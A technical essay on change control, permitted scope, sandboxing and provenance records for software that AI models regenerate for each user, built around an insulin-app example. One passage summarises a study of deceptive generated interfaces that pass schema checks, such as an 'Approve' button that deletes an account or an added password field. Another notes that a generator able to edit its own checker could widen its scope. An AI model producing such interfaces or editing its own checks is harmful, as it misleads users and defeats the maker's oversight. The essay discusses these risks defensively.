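# Change control and validation for software that AI regenerates for each user

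## What per-user regeneration is and what change control assumes

In per-user regeneration, an AI model writes or rewrites part of a software product for one person after the product is released. Two people who open the same app may then be running different code. By contrast, a software company has usually written one program, tested it and sent identical copies to everybody.

Change control is the procedure an organisation uses to propose, assess, approve and record changes to a product, and to reverse them if necessary. Regulators require makers of medical devices and aircraft software to follow strict versions of it, while ordinary software companies follow looser ones because unreviewed changes break things. All these versions assume that a program stays the same between releases, which is no longer true when AI regenerates the software for each user.

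The *generator* is the model plus its instructions, tools and settings. A *variant* is what the generator produces for one user at one time, whether a whole program or part of one. The *shared base* is the part of the product that is the same for every user and that the generator is not allowed to change.

### Where the definition stops

Products varied from user to user long before language models, so the definition must distinguish per-user regeneration from older kinds of variation. A workable test is that code counts as regenerated for a user if no one at the maker could have read it before that user's request.

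Settings easily pass that test. Every copy includes dark mode, and the user only switches it on. Feature flags also pass. A flag is a switch that lets a company turn finished code on for some users and leave it off for others. In an A/B test, the company sets the flag at random to measure which version does better. Flags make products less uniform than people tend to think. Twenty on-off flags allow 2^20 combinations, a little over a million, and no company tests them all. But engineers wrote every branch in advance and can read it, and anyone who has the release and the twenty values can reconstruct what a given user had.

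Personalised content also differs from per-user regeneration. Two people see different posts in a news feed, but the same program displays them. The distinction is less clear when a chatbot's answer contains a working calculator, because the answer then includes code as well as content.

Developers' own use of AI falls outside the definition. Even if a model writes every line of a banking app, ordinary change control applies as long as the bank's engineers merge the code into one codebase and ship one release.

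### What people are running now

Per-user regeneration varies in how often AI writes new code and how much of the program that code covers. A model might write one small tool for every question or rework an entire application twice a year.

The case with the widest reach is Intelligent UI, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT with its GPT-6 models on 7 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), ChatGPT can now include interactive elements such as calculators, bill splitters and games in an answer, and can determine automatically when an answer needs one. The rollout began that day for the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and a day later for the Free and Go plans. GPT-6 Sol serves the first group and GPT-6 Luna the second, each at several levels of reasoning effort, so two people who type the same request may be using different models. OpenAI did not specify in that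 release-notes entry whether the model writes each tool as new code or assembles it from prepared components, which strongly affects what can go wrong.

A few weeks after the launch, the technology site Android Authority published *I made 4 apps with ChatGPT's Intelligent UI*, in which Pathak (2026) described trying the feature on everyday tasks. A bill splitter worked and handled tips and custom shares. A planner for a three-day trip to Goa also worked. It asked follow-up questions, then produced a refined itinerary and a budgeting tool. A Formula 1 app looked good but gave only the top three drivers in the standings, and it included a note that it would not update itself. A coffee-brewing companion had presets, adjustable variables, a tasting journal and a timer. The timer did not work, even after ChatGPT rebuilt the whole app, and the journal kept its entries only for the current session.

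Four requests by one reporter are weak evidence of how often such tools fail, but they better illustrate how the tools change. Pathak would have to run the prompt again to get next week's race, which makes regeneration the update mechanism. Regeneration was also the remedy for the faulty coffee timer, but the new variant had the same fault.

NanoClaw is at the other end of the scale of extent. It is an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's own machine, takes instructions through messaging apps and carries out tasks. VentureBeat dates its debut to 31 January 2026. By the end of October, more than 31,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub had starred it, which bookmarks a project and shows interest in it. In March, its founder explained in *NanoClaw has no features (and that's a good thing)* (Cohen, 2026) that he had deliberately left out Telegram, WhatsApp, Gmail and everything else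 that connects an assistant to its owner's life. Users add these by running *skills*. Each skill contains some reference code and a text file explaining how an integration should work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads the instructions and merges the code into the user's copy. If the user has already changed that copy, Claude resolves the conflicts.

In Cohen's example, one user builds a connection to Spotify and shares it as a skill. The skill covers only the core connection, so a second user asks Claude to make it play existing playlists, and a third asks for control over podcast speed. Each now has a program that nobody else has. Cohen regards this as the point of the project and calls the result "ultra-bespoke software".

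Two of Anthropic's own features fall in between. *Customize Claude Code with mods in TypeScript* describes small functions that can rewrite Claude Code's prompts, block risky commands or replace built-in features. Users can write these mods or ask Claude Code to write them. The other feature, in beta since late November, is for artifacts, the small interactive programs that Claude writes during a conversation. *Turn artifacts into Mac and Windows apps* (2026) describes how people can open the ones they use every day like any other desktop app. Here a model writes the code once and the owner keeps it, and may return to it now and then, as Pathak does with a budgeting tool that Claude made.

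| Case | When new code appears | How much the model writes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent UI | When an answer calls for a tool | One small tool inside a conversation | No user data after the session |
| Artifacts as desktop apps | Once, then when the owner asks | A whole small program | The program |
| Claude Code mods | When a user adds a mod | Functions inside a large product | The mod, which users can share |
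| NanoClaw | When a user runs a skill or asks for a change | Potentially any file | The user's own codebase |

It is unclear how much this matters. Cohen reports that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, expects highly custom, ephemeral apps to replace the app store. Most AI-written code, however, goes into durable codebases that teams share, and vendors build products for those teams. In the weeks before Intelligent UI appeared, OpenAI also announced a tool for reviewing pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) and another that scans repositories and checks each new commit. Pathak decided he would rather keep his coffee notes in a dedicated app.

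The objection is right about where most code is kept, so small tools such as bill splitters are no reason to abandon ordinary change control. It is weaker as a reason to ignore the problem. The share of all code is a poor measure of exposure, since a fifty-line tool that a model writes afresh for each of a million people adds nothing to any shared repository but still runs a million times. The word "ephemeral" also conflates being short-lived with having only one user. A NanoClaw user may keep the same code under version control for years and still be the only person who runs it. Keeping the code restores much of what change control needs for that one copy, but it does much less for a maker who is responsible for all the copies.

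### How a change reaches a fixed program

Suppose a company makes an app for people who take insulin. The app has screens for logging meals and glucose readings, reminders to measure and inject, weekly summaries for patient and doctor, and a calculator that proposes a dose. At first, every patient has the same code, and the company changes it in the ordinary way.

1. **Request.** A clinic asks for the mealtime reminder to arrive fifteen minutes before the meal. Someone writes the request down, with the reason for it.
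2. **Impact assessment.** An engineer works out what else the change touches. The weekly summary uses the same meal schedule as the reminder. A clinician adds that a patient who injects early and then skips the meal could end up with dangerously low blood sugar.
3. **Approval.** A person with the authority to do so decides whether the change goes ahead and what evidence it will need.
4. **Build.** Engineers edit the source code, and a build system turns it into the program that will ship.
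5. **Test.** Testers try the new reminder and run the old tests again, in case the edit has broken something elsewhere.
6. **Release.** The company gives the build a version number, say 4.2, and sends it out, often to a small share of patients first.
7. **Record.** The company files the request, the assessment, the approver's name, the code and the test results under that number.

All seven steps depend on a *baseline*, an approved and recorded version that the company compares later changes against. Version 4.1 is the baseline for 4.2, and once 4.2 has completed the steps, it becomes the baseline for the next version. Without a baseline, the engineer in the second step has no version on which to assess a change's impact.

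Testing also covers two jobs. *Verification* means showing that the program meets its stated requirements, in this case that the reminder fires fifteen minutes before the scheduled meal. *Validation* means showing that it meets its users' needs in its intended use. If the reminder always fired on time but reached most patients on the drive home, where they dismissed it and forgot, the company would have verified the change but failed to validate it.

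Small software projects follow much the same cycle with fewer approvals, and NanoClaw does so for its common core. Its maintainers publish releases through a protected process with required approvers and write a changelog entry for each. They never move a published tag, the label that ties a version number to one exact state of the code, so someone who has forked the project (made a personal copy to modify) can pin that copy to a known release. This change control covers the core but not the changes Claude then makes to a fork, which are left to the owner.

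### The same app with a generator

Now the company uses a generator to rewrite the screens, reminders and summaries for each patient as treatment, routine and preferences change. A patient with poor eyesight gets two large buttons, and a nurse on rotating shifts gets reminders that follow the rota. The dose calculator stays in the shared base and is identical for everyone.

Some deployed products are already partway to per-user regeneration. Since 28 September, ChatGPT users have been able to select a chart, metric or record in the Health tab and get an explanation based on their connected health information. By the test given earlier, this is personalised content, because the model explains the chart but does not write the tab itself. The diabetes app goes beyond personalised content.

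Keeping the calculator fixed protects it less than one might hope. A common formula for a mealtime dose has two terms, one for the food and one to correct the current glucose level:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor

A patient is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate and needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams. The glucose reading is 180 mg/dL, the target is 120, and each unit lowers glucose by 30, so the calculator computes a dose of 6 + 2 = 8 units. If a newly generated screen passes along an older reading of 240, the calculator computes 6 + 4 = 10 units, even though the generator has not changed it and it still works as designed. The two extra units would lower the patient's glucose to about 60 mg/dL, and doctors treat anything under 70 as low.

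### What the frozen program made possible

In the app's first form, the company could review, reproduce, compare and roll back version 4.2 because the program did not change. The generator interferes with each of these tasks.

**Review** means that someone examines the code before patients run it. With one release a month, a company has time to review thoroughly. If 10,000 patients each get one rewrite a week, there are 520,000 variants a year. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 86,700 hours, or the full-time work of about 48 people, and ten minutes is not long for unfamiliar code that affects insulin. Patients would also have to wait for review, when the main appeal of these changes is that they arrive immediately.

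NanoClaw relies on users to review their own code. Cohen argues that people who have only the code they chose to add can audit all of it, and in March he put the amount at a few thousand lines. By late October, NanoClaw's home page listed about 29,300 lines in 200 files, which is still small compared with the 434,453 lines it listed for OpenClaw, the larger agent to which NanoClaw is an alternative. According to the page, understanding NanoClaw takes an afternoon. Reading every line in four hours would mean reading about two lines a second, so "understand" must mean something less than an audit. On the same page, the maintainers tell newcomers that they don't need to know how to code, because a coding agent can make later changes for them. Self-review is a safeguard for a programmer who is willing to do it, but not for the nurse with the rota.

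**Reproduction** is how engineers investigate a complaint. They install version 4.2, repeat what the patient did and watch what happens. With a generator, version 4.2 identifies only the shared base, and the engineers need the variant that this patient had on that morning. Running the generator again may not reproduce it, because language models usually pick their output partly at random, the vendor may have replaced the model, and the patient's data have changed. Pathak's coffee timer is a small example. It failed, ChatGPT rebuilt it, and it failed again. Unless somebody kept both versions, nobody can find out whether the two failures had the same cause. Keeping every variant would solve much of this problem, but it would require more storage and reduce privacy, since a program written around a patient's treatment reveals a good deal about the patient.

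Comparing versions saves testing effort. If version 4.2 differs from 4.1 in twelve lines, testers know where to focus. But a regenerated screen may differ from its predecessor in every line and behave identically, or differ in one line and misreport a glucose reading, so testers can infer little from the size of the difference.

NanoClaw's users meet another form of the problem whenever the common core changes. Git, the version-control system they use, merges two sets of edits by comparing each with the last version they shared. It cannot merge them automatically when the maintainers and the user have both changed the same passage. NanoClaw's documentation calls the result a "merge fight" that gets worse the more a user has customised. The maintainers' remedy is to keep each change as a separate skill beside the core, with a test for every place where the two touch, and they warn that they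 cannot protect edits made directly to the core. In the more radical method of skills.sh's *migrate-nanoclaw*, the agent writes a guide to what the user wanted and how the old code did it, takes a clean copy of the new core, and reapplies the customisations from the guide. This avoids conflicts because nothing is merged. The user carries a description with code snippets from one version to the next, and the agent no longer edits the old program.

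Comparison across users matters more to a company with patients. Suppose 40 people out of 10,000 report a missed reminder. If they all run version 4.2, the reports probably have one cause, and the company can look for it in one place. If they run 40 different variants, the reports may come from one recurring fault in the generator or from many unrelated errors, and the company cannot tell which from the count. Likewise, a month without trouble on one patient's variant is only weak evidence that another patient's variant, or the same patient's next one, will work.

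**Rollback** returns users to an earlier version. For the fixed app, the company withdraws 4.2 and reissues 4.1, whose behavior it knows from months of use. For a regenerated app, the maker can return users only to variants it has kept. Pathak found no single place in ChatGPT to retrieve old mini apps, and a user who runs the prompt again gets a new one.

NanoClaw does better, because the procedure in skills.sh's *update-nanoclaw* has the agent make a timestamped backup of the user's copy before changing anything, so the user can always restore it. But the backup is a program that one person was running, and possibly nobody ever approved it. That may be good enough for a chat assistant. In the diabetes app, an old variant can also be out of date in a way that version 4.1 never was, because the generator wrote it around the patient's circumstances at the time. If the nurse's doctor changed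 the insulin schedule on Monday morning, going back to Sunday's reminders restores the old schedule along with the old code.

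## Limiting what the generator may change

A company that cannot read 520,000 variants a year can still decide in advance what a variant may contain. The *permitted scope* is the stated set of things the generator may change. A narrow scope gives a variant fewer ways to go wrong but allows less personalisation. Existing products and prototypes range from models that choose finished parts from a list to one that draws the whole screen without writing code.

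### Choosing from a catalogue

A2UI, short for "Agent to UI", is Google's open protocol for interfaces that a model composes on the spot. Google made it public in December 2025 and released the first stable version on 11 November 2026. In *A2UI 1.0*, Motwani (2026) names Atlassian, Bloomberg and ByteDance among the companies building with it.

The developer starts with a catalogue of the components the app can draw and the properties each one accepts. The model receives the catalogue and the user's request, and returns a message in JSON, a plain-text data format, that names components and fills in their properties. Fixed code in the app, called the *renderer*, draws them. The model never sends HTML or scripts to the user's device. The basic catalogue in A2UI's *Catalogs* has 18 components, including text, buttons and sliders, and 14 functions for jobs such as formatting a date. A company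 can replace the basic catalogue with its own.

Because the message is data, a checker can compare it with the catalogue field by field. In one of A2UI's examples, a flight card must have a flight number and may sit only inside a column or a list. If the model breaks either rule, the system returns an error identifying the faulty part, and the model can try again. This check is essential because nothing forces the model to follow the catalogue while it writes, and since version 0.9 A2UI has relied on validating the message afterwards.

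*shinygenui* (Xiao, 2026) applies the same idea to Shiny, a framework for building data apps in R. The model requests each component through a tool call, a structured request with typed arguments, and the package checks the arguments before it runs any of the component's code. Developers can build a separate catalogue for each session, so the allowed values can depend on the data. For example, a chart might accept only the names of columns in the current dataset. If the model invents a column, the package rejects the call and returns an error message. The package also records successful changes so that a user can replay an interface later without the model, although sliders return to their defaults. Xiao concedes that this approach is less flexible than free-form code but prefers it because it is predictable.

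### Filling in a description that fixed code renders

Developers can also have the model describe the information and let fixed rules pick the widgets, which the model picks itself when it works from a catalogue. *Software as Content* (Xie and Xie, 2026) summarises a research system, Jelly, that works this way. From the user's prompt, the model writes a schema of objects and their relations, plus a graph of which items depend on which. Fixed mapping rules turn this description into a screen. For the nurse on rotating shifts, such a generator could define a "shift" with a start, an end and meals attached, even if no developer had thought of shifts.

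The maker can test the mapping rules once, since they are the same for everyone. Each new description needs a check for broken references, wrong types and values that depend on themselves. Chen and colleagues describe interfaces as finite state machines, which list the possible states and the moves between them. A checker can follow every move in such a list and find any screen that the user cannot leave or that has no path to the dose calculator.

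However, descriptions can also contain logic. The A2UI specification (2025) includes a submit button that stays disabled until the user accepts the terms and gives an email address or phone number. A model could use the same operators to disable the button for reporting low blood sugar, and the message would still be well-formed data.

### Writing free code in a sandbox

In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini models write a complete web page for each request. The model receives the request, long instructions (about 3,000 words in an early prototype) and access to search and image generation. Small programs then repair common faults, and the user's browser runs the resulting page.

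To find out whether people liked the results, the researchers drew 100 prompts at random from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and dropped eight. They compared the generated page for each remaining prompt with a page by a human expert, the top Google result, plain text, and the formatted text that chatbots normally produce. Two raters judged each pair and could choose either option or neither. They chose the generated page over formatted text in 82.8% of judgments and the formatted text in 13.9%. When the alternative was the expert's page, they chose the expert's page 50.0% of the time and the generated page 35.3%. On a second set of 100 prompts, mostly requests for information, raters chose the generated page over formatted text 90.5% of the time, but they chose the expert's page over the generated page 55.5% of the time and the generated page 30.0%.

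The experts were 18 freelance web developers who earned $100 to $130 a page. They typically spent three to five hours on each page and could use AI tools. The model often took a minute or two. Raters saw saved pages, so this delay did not affect their votes, but it would matter to a patient who wants to log a meal.

Error rates fell sharply with newer models. On the LMArena prompts, 60% of outputs from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 29% from Gemini 2.0 Flash had errors, compared with 0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3. Leviathan and colleagues still list occasional JavaScript, CSS and HTML errors as a limitation. A page can also run without errors and still give a wrong date, so a 0% error rate does not show that the pages were correct. The preference votes are weak validation, and the study included no verification against stated requirements. Pathak's coffee app also had many merits, but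 its timer was a problem.

A checker can verify less here than with a catalogue, because there is no list of permitted parts to compare the code with. It can still confirm that the code parses, and the maker can test a variant or try to prove something about it before it runs. But makers depend more on containment, which means running the code in a *sandbox*, an environment that cuts it off from the rest of the app and the device.

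### Drawing the screen frame by frame

Runway, which makes video-generation models, has built an interface with no code behind it. *Solaris* (Alaluf, Geyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which generates the screen as video. It starts from an image, such as a photograph of a shop, and receives the user's clicks, drags and typing. A language model tracks the session, determines what each action should do and writes prompts for a video model, which draws the next frames. In one scene, the same drag can zoom in on a wrist or measure a hand.

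The team compared Solaris with interfaces coded by Claude Opus 5, giving both the same starting images and requests. In nearly 7,500 judgments across 30 examples, 250 participants preferred Solaris to the coded version by 62% to 25% for following the instruction and by 72% to 21% for natural behaviour. But the published examples include elements that float upward after a click and a camera that pans from a lighthouse to the waves, both of which suit a video model. Neither question covered whether the labels or numbers on the screen were correct.

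Solaris draws a button only as pixels, so a checker can't compare the button's label with its action. It also can't inspect the pixels until the model has drawn them, and a ten-minute session at 24 frames a second has 14,400 frames. Character recognition could extract the words, but Alaluf and colleagues list stable, legible text among the unsolved problems, along with long sessions and support for screen readers. They also warn that in instructional or commercial use, "a convincing wrong answer is worse than no answer". That seems enough to rule out the design for glucose readings. A maker could still log the language model's prompts and have ordinary code draw fixed elements on top of the video.

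### How a maker enforces the limits

A limit written into a generator's prompt holds only if the model complies. For example, the instructions that Leviathan and colleagues published from their early prototype forbid the generated page to use browser storage or to reach the window that contains it. A browser can enforce both rules if the maker puts the page in an *iframe*, which embeds it in another page, and turns on the browser's sandbox setting. With no exceptions, this setting blocks all scripts. The maker can also allow scripts but still deny them access to the surrounding page and its stored data.

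Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) calls this approach heavy and visually disjointed, and says it complicates security boundaries. A2UI sends data instead, but a catalogue can still allow code. According to the project's README, developers can wrap an iframe as a custom component. A2UI leaves the sandboxing policy for such components to them, so a catalogue with one badly isolated iframe restricts very little.

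Argument checks control what passes between the variant and the shared base. They can cover who makes a request as well as what it contains. In A2UI, each function has a setting for whether the agent, the renderer or both may call it. The function that opens a web address runs only when the user takes an action such as tapping a button, and the renderer must refuse any remote call to it from the agent.

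In the earlier dosing error, a generated screen passed the calculator an old glucose reading of 240. A check on type and range would not have caught this, because 240 is a plausible reading. A better limit is to accept no readings from the variant. The variant can request that the shared base open the calculator, and the base then fetches the latest reading, checks its age and shows it to the patient with its time.

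Data permissions apply separately to what the generator receives while it writes and what the variant can access while it runs. Motwani explains that A2UI can attach values on the server, so that sensitive ones never reach the model. The diabetes generator likewise needs the patient's preference for large type and a chart of recent readings, but not the readings themselves. The finished variant can display the readings without permission to change them or the treatment settings.

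Network access should be off by default, since even a request for an image can send information out. In the Google prototype, pages fetched images from addresses containing search words the model chose. A post-processor also put working API keys, which let a program use an online service, into the generated code. These practices pose little risk on a page about the history of tea, but in a health app, an image address could carry a glucose reading off the phone, and faulty code could misuse whatever access its key gave it. It is safer for the shared base to hold the keys and make a fixed set of requests for the variant.

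Finally, the variant must be unable to write to the shared base. The maker can run the two as separate processes, give the variant no write access to the base's files and let it communicate only through messages that the base checks. Aviation similarly separates protected components from modifiable ones. NanoClaw has no such barrier, since Claude can edit any file in a user's copy. The catalogue, the checker and the list of permissions also belong in the base, because a generator that could edit them could widen its own scope.

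### What a valid screen can still get wrong

These controls restrict a screen's parts and its access, but they do little to keep the screen from misleading the user. In *AegisUI*, Uddin and Hajira (2026) built deceptive interface descriptions that passed every schema check. One had an "Approve" button that deleted an account, another displayed an internal salary field, and a third added a password field to a payment form. Google Cloud claims that the catalogue prevents a remote agent from injecting code or stealing credentials through a widget. The claim about code is fair, but an approved text field with the wrong label may be enough to steal a password. Uddin and Hajira trained detectors on synthetic examples, and the best one missed about a quarter of the attacks. The attacks were deliberate, but a generator could produce the same mismatches by accident.

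The diabetes app is vulnerable to a less obvious version of this problem. In A2UI, a text component accepts either fixed words or a link to live data, so a generated screen could put the fixed word "Now" above a linked reading that is an hour old. Both pieces of text would pass validation, but the patient would see 112 without knowing that the current value is 64. The model could also enter 112 as a fixed value, because properties that accept live numbers accept fixed ones too. Components can carry a separate label for assistive technology and a flag that hides them from it, so a patient using a screen reader may hear something different from what the screen displays.

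The company can prevent the false "Now" by replacing separate text components with a single reading component that always displays the value, unit and time together. The generator can move this component but not split it. Large components generally preserve more meaning but leave less to personalise than small ones such as plain text and rows. A catalogue's safety therefore depends heavily on the size of its components, which a rule of "approved components only" does not specify.

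Approved parts do not guarantee a consistent appearance either. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, point out that such a rule can exclude a good custom widget and still allow combinations that clash with the rest of the app. They instead score the finished screen for *design conformance*, meaning how well it matches the designer's intent. A neural network turns each screenshot into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its visual style. The system averages the vectors of several reference screens and compares a new screen with that average:

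score = α × cos(new screen, reference average) − c

The cosine increases as the two vectors point more closely in the same direction, and the system learns the constants α and c. The team built its training and test comparisons from 2,071 screenshots of 52 apps. On apps held back from training, the scorer identified which of two screens came from the same app as the references 91.3% of the time, slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at 94.7%. It did better than Luna on subtler comparisons, scoring 82.4% at telling an original from a model's reconstruction and 72.7% at ranking blends of two apps' styles.

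Lee and colleagues then asked 12 design practitioners to correct generated screens for two apps each, with four screens per app. The system used their choices and edits to update its prompt, reference screens and scorer. In blind comparisons on other screen descriptions, the practitioners preferred the updated system's output in 61.5% of the 239 comparisons that were not ties. Eight practitioners favoured it overall, three were evenly split and one favoured the original. In a separate test, the scorer ranked the practitioner's chosen screen above a rejected one 64.7% of the time by the last round, compared with 50% for guessing. The scorer was predicting more than style, because practitioners had also weighed usability and how much repair a screen needed.

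Scoring the generated screens helps a designer but is a weak safety control. In deployment, the system generates eight screens and picks the highest scorer, so one reaches the user even if all eight are poor. The scorer also works only from screenshots and is meant to judge style rather than content, so a false "Now" label in the right typeface would barely affect the score.

### A permitted scope for the diabetes app

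The company can write its scope as three lists and treat anything unlisted as unchangeable until someone reviews it. The entries below are illustrative, and clinicians would have to set the actual bounds.

**Free to change**

- The order and grouping of the meal log, history and weekly summary
- Colours and decoration outside warnings and glucose readings
- Shortcuts to the patient's usual meals
- Greetings, and headings that do not mention readings or treatment

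**Changeable within bounds**

- Text and button size, but never below the phone's own text-size setting
- Reminder times, within the window that the clinician has set for each meal or injection
- Charts of past readings, provided that they keep the units, the target range and the line that marks low glucose
- Labels on readings, from a list of approved phrases and always with the time
- The emphasis of the weekly summary, provided that it reports every low reading
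- The number of notices a day, up to a fixed limit

**Never changeable**

- The dose calculator and the patient's treatment settings
- The way readings reach the calculator, and the confirmation screen before a dose
- The low-glucose warning, including its threshold, wording, sound, colour, position and spoken text
- The button for calling emergency help
- The checker, the permissions, the records and these three lists

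The app can use different designs for different parts. A page of meal ideas could be freely generated code in a sandbox with no network connection and no access to readings. Screens that display readings should come from a catalogue, and the warning should come from fixed code.

The entry for the warning is detailed because merely forbidding the generator to delete or edit the warning would not ensure that the patient sees it. Suppose the phone screen is 800 points high. A heading takes up 40 points and two buttons take up 120 each, so the warning starts at 280 and the patient sees all of it. If the generator enlarges the buttons to 380 points each for the patient with poor eyesight, the warning starts at 800, just below the visible screen. The generator has used only approved components, changed only their size and left the warning's code alone, but a patient whose glucose has fallen to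 64 may never scroll down to the warning.

Under the fuller rule, the shared base draws the warning in a reserved position above everything else. This stops the large buttons from hiding the warning and prevents most, but not all, other ways of hiding it.

| What the variant does | Does the scope prevent harm? |
|---|---|
| Omits the warning | Yes, because the shared base draws it |
| Opens a panel over it | Yes, because the warning is in a higher layer |
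| Uses pale text on a pale background | Yes, because the warning has its own colours |
| Silences the screen reader | Yes, if the base controls the spoken text |
| Greets the patient with "You're doing great today" | No, because greetings are free to change |
| Sends many harmless notices that resemble the warning | Only partly, because the limit covers their number and not their appearance |

The company could deal with the greeting by replacing the variant with a fixed screen, the same for every patient, whenever glucose is low. This is probably the right choice, but low blood sugar can cause confusion, so patients would lose their familiar layout when they might find a new one hardest to use. The fixed screen would have to follow the phone's text-size setting, and patients would need to practise with it beforehand. It would not solve the problem of look-alike notices, which patients may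 learn to dismiss over several weeks and many variants, even though each variant stays within the scope.

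## Identifying and rebuilding the program a user ran

A patient tells the maker of the diabetes app that she dismissed a low-glucose warning on Tuesday evening because it looked like an ordinary notice. Before the company can decide whether its permitted scope was too loose, it has to find the screen she saw. A version number identifies only the shared base, so the company also needs an identifier for her variant and a copy it can show is the one she ran.

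### Naming a program by its content

Someone at a software company normally assigns each release a version number. That is impractical for 520,000 variants a year, or about one a minute, so it is easier to compute each name from the program itself. A *cryptographic hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string called a *digest*. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters. The digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so two people whose files have the same digest can assume the files are identical.

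Git already names every saved state of the code this way. For a maker with many users, the digest is most useful if the phone computes it. The shared base can hash each variant just before running it, send the digest to the company's log and refuse to run any variant the company has no record of. The log then covers the programs that ran, not only those the generator sent. The two can differ if a download fails or a user edits the code.

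The variant's digest is not quite enough, because a variant does nothing without the base. In A2UI, for example, the same message can draw a different screen after the maker updates the renderer. The full name therefore has to cover both:

program ID = H(base digest, variant digest)

Here H is the hash function, and a change to either part gives a new ID. The main weakness of these IDs is that they show only whether two programs are identical, since an extra blank line changes the digest as thoroughly as a new dosing rule does.

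### One base with a branch for each user

In AI Engineer's conference talk *The Pipeline Is Dead* (2026), Iris ten Teije, a co-founder of the startup Differ, describes an architecture that depends on this kind of naming. Differ's customers would deploy one shared base, called a "stem", and each user would run a personal branch of it, called a "divergence". Divergences are immutable, so the system makes changes by adding a new divergence and keeping the old one. The software is the stem plus all the divergences. To find out what a particular person is running, an engineer searches a graph of how the branches arose instead of looking up a version number.

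The graph also has to record why each branch exists. Ten Teije wants engineers to be able to trace any version back through three steps: a signal, a recommendation and the resulting adaptation. In her example, an investor uses a customer database designed for salespeople and keeps logging who introduced her to each founder. The system detects the habit (the signal), proposes a separate place for introductions (the recommendation) and writes the code for it (the adaptation). If the new screen loses a contact, an engineer can check whether the system misinterpreted her habit or wrote faulty code for a sensible recommendation.

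A lineage record would also help the company investigate the missed reminders that 40 patients reported, because it could search for what those patients' variants have in common. Suppose 36 of the 40 have variants written after the generator's instructions changed on 3 June, but only 2,000 of all 10,000 patients do. If the change were irrelevant, about 8 of the 40 would have such a variant. The difference would be a strong lead, though patients with recent variants may also be newer to the app and more likely to set up their reminders wrongly.

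Differ has not finished building this. Ten Teije lists lineage among several hard problems and concedes, "We haven't solved all of them". Another of these problems is how to update the stem when perhaps a million people have different branches. Her principle is "Don't merge code, merge intent, merge outcome", but the talk gives no algorithm for merging either. The principle also makes identification harder, because if the system rewrites every branch to fit a new stem, every digest changes and only the recorded intent connects a patient's new program to the old one.

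A chief technology officer objected to ten Teije that one AI-generated codebase was already hard to reason about, and that millions would multiply the problem. She replied that each branch is isolated, so a bad one affects only one user and can be reversed without changing the others. If the isolation works, it would limit the damage from any one branch, but she does not explain in the talk how Differ would enforce it. Explaining the 40 complaints would still require the record.

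### What a version record has to contain

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) has a format for recording how software was built that covers much of what a generator needs to record. SLSA is an industry specification for protecting software from tampering on its way to users. Its *provenance* record contains the digest of the finished program, the build parameters, the other input files, the system that ran the build, and the start and finish times. A sufficient record for a variant would add several fields.

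| Field | Contents | Why the maker needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | Digest and complete source | To inspect or run the program again |
| Shared base | Digest of the base, including any renderer and catalogue | The variant does not work alone |
| Generator | Exact model version, with digests of the instructions and tools | To find all variants from a faulty generator |
| Settings | Temperature, random seed and serving configuration | To attempt an identical rerun |
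| Reason | The user's request or the signal that prompted the change | To explain why the variant exists |
| Context | References to the user data that the model received | To find errors that depend on the data |
| Tool results | Search results, images and other material fetched while writing | The same search may give different results tomorrow |
| Parent | Digest of the variant it replaced | To trace the lineage |
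| Checks | Versions of the permitted scope and checker, with the outcome | To find variants that passed a faulty check |
| Times | When the generator wrote it and when the phone started and stopped using it | To establish what ran on Tuesday evening |
| Signature | The generating service's digital signature over the record | To detect later alterations |

SLSA distinguishes external parameters, which come from outside the build system, from internal parameters, which the system sets itself. The record must include the external ones, but the internal ones are optional because SLSA treats the build system as trusted. For an AI generator, the patient's request is external and the company's instructions are internal. Leaving out the instructions would be a mistake, since a bad instruction can affect thousands of variants.

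The generator field is the hardest to fill in. A company that runs an open-weight model can hash the model's files, but one that rents a model usually has only the vendor's name for it, and the vendor may change the serving software without changing that name. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) has published a format for signing model files and plans to include details such as the model version, hardware and training data sources. Customers would benefit only if the vendor supplied such a signature with each response, or at least committed to the version that produced it.

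Storage should be manageable. If a large service produces 10 million variants a day at 200 kB each, it needs 2 TB a day, or 730 TB a year, before it removes duplicates. If it names files by their content, identical files have the same name and it can keep just one copy. It can also store components separately. If 90% of each variant consists of components it already has, the daily total falls to 200 GB. The diabetes app's 520,000 variants would take up only 104 GB a year even without these savings. Tool results could be larger than the code, though, especially if the generator makes images.

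### Keeping context and honouring erasure

The record of why the nurse gets a reminder at 3 p.m. contains a work rota and an insulin schedule. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, companies may keep personal data only as long as they need it, and people can ask for erasure. There are exceptions, including for data that another law requires the company to keep, but an immutable history of every user's variants conflicts with these rules.

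The company can reduce the conflict by splitting the record into two parts, one containing digests, version numbers, times and check results, and the other containing the request, the context and the variant's source, encrypted with a separate key for each patient. When a patient asks for erasure, the company deletes the encrypted part and destroys the key, which makes any forgotten backup unreadable. The lineage stays intact because later records refer to the deleted variant only by its digest.

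However, digests can reveal personal data. There are only 361 whole-number glucose readings from 40 to 400, so anyone who finds the digest of a reading can hash all 361 and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the reading before hashing prevents this, provided that the company deletes the random value along with the rest. Generated code can also contain personal data. For example, a model may write the nurse's night shifts directly into a heading instead of referring to the rota. If the generator must refer to such data rather than copy it, the code reveals less and the company can keep it for longer.

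After an erasure, the company can still count the variant among those a faulty generator produced, but it can no longer see what the patient saw. It should therefore base the normal retention period on how late complaints tend to arrive. It needs to keep more data, for longer, for an app that affects insulin doses than for one that splits bills.

### Rebuilding a program from its source

A digest and a stored copy show that a file has not changed since the company recorded it. They do not show where the file came from, which is the problem that *reproducible builds* address. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and settings gets the same bits. Dietrich and Hassanshahi (2026), in *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds*, write the rule for two separate builds as:

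src₁ = src₂ ⇒ build₁(src₁) = build₂(src₂)

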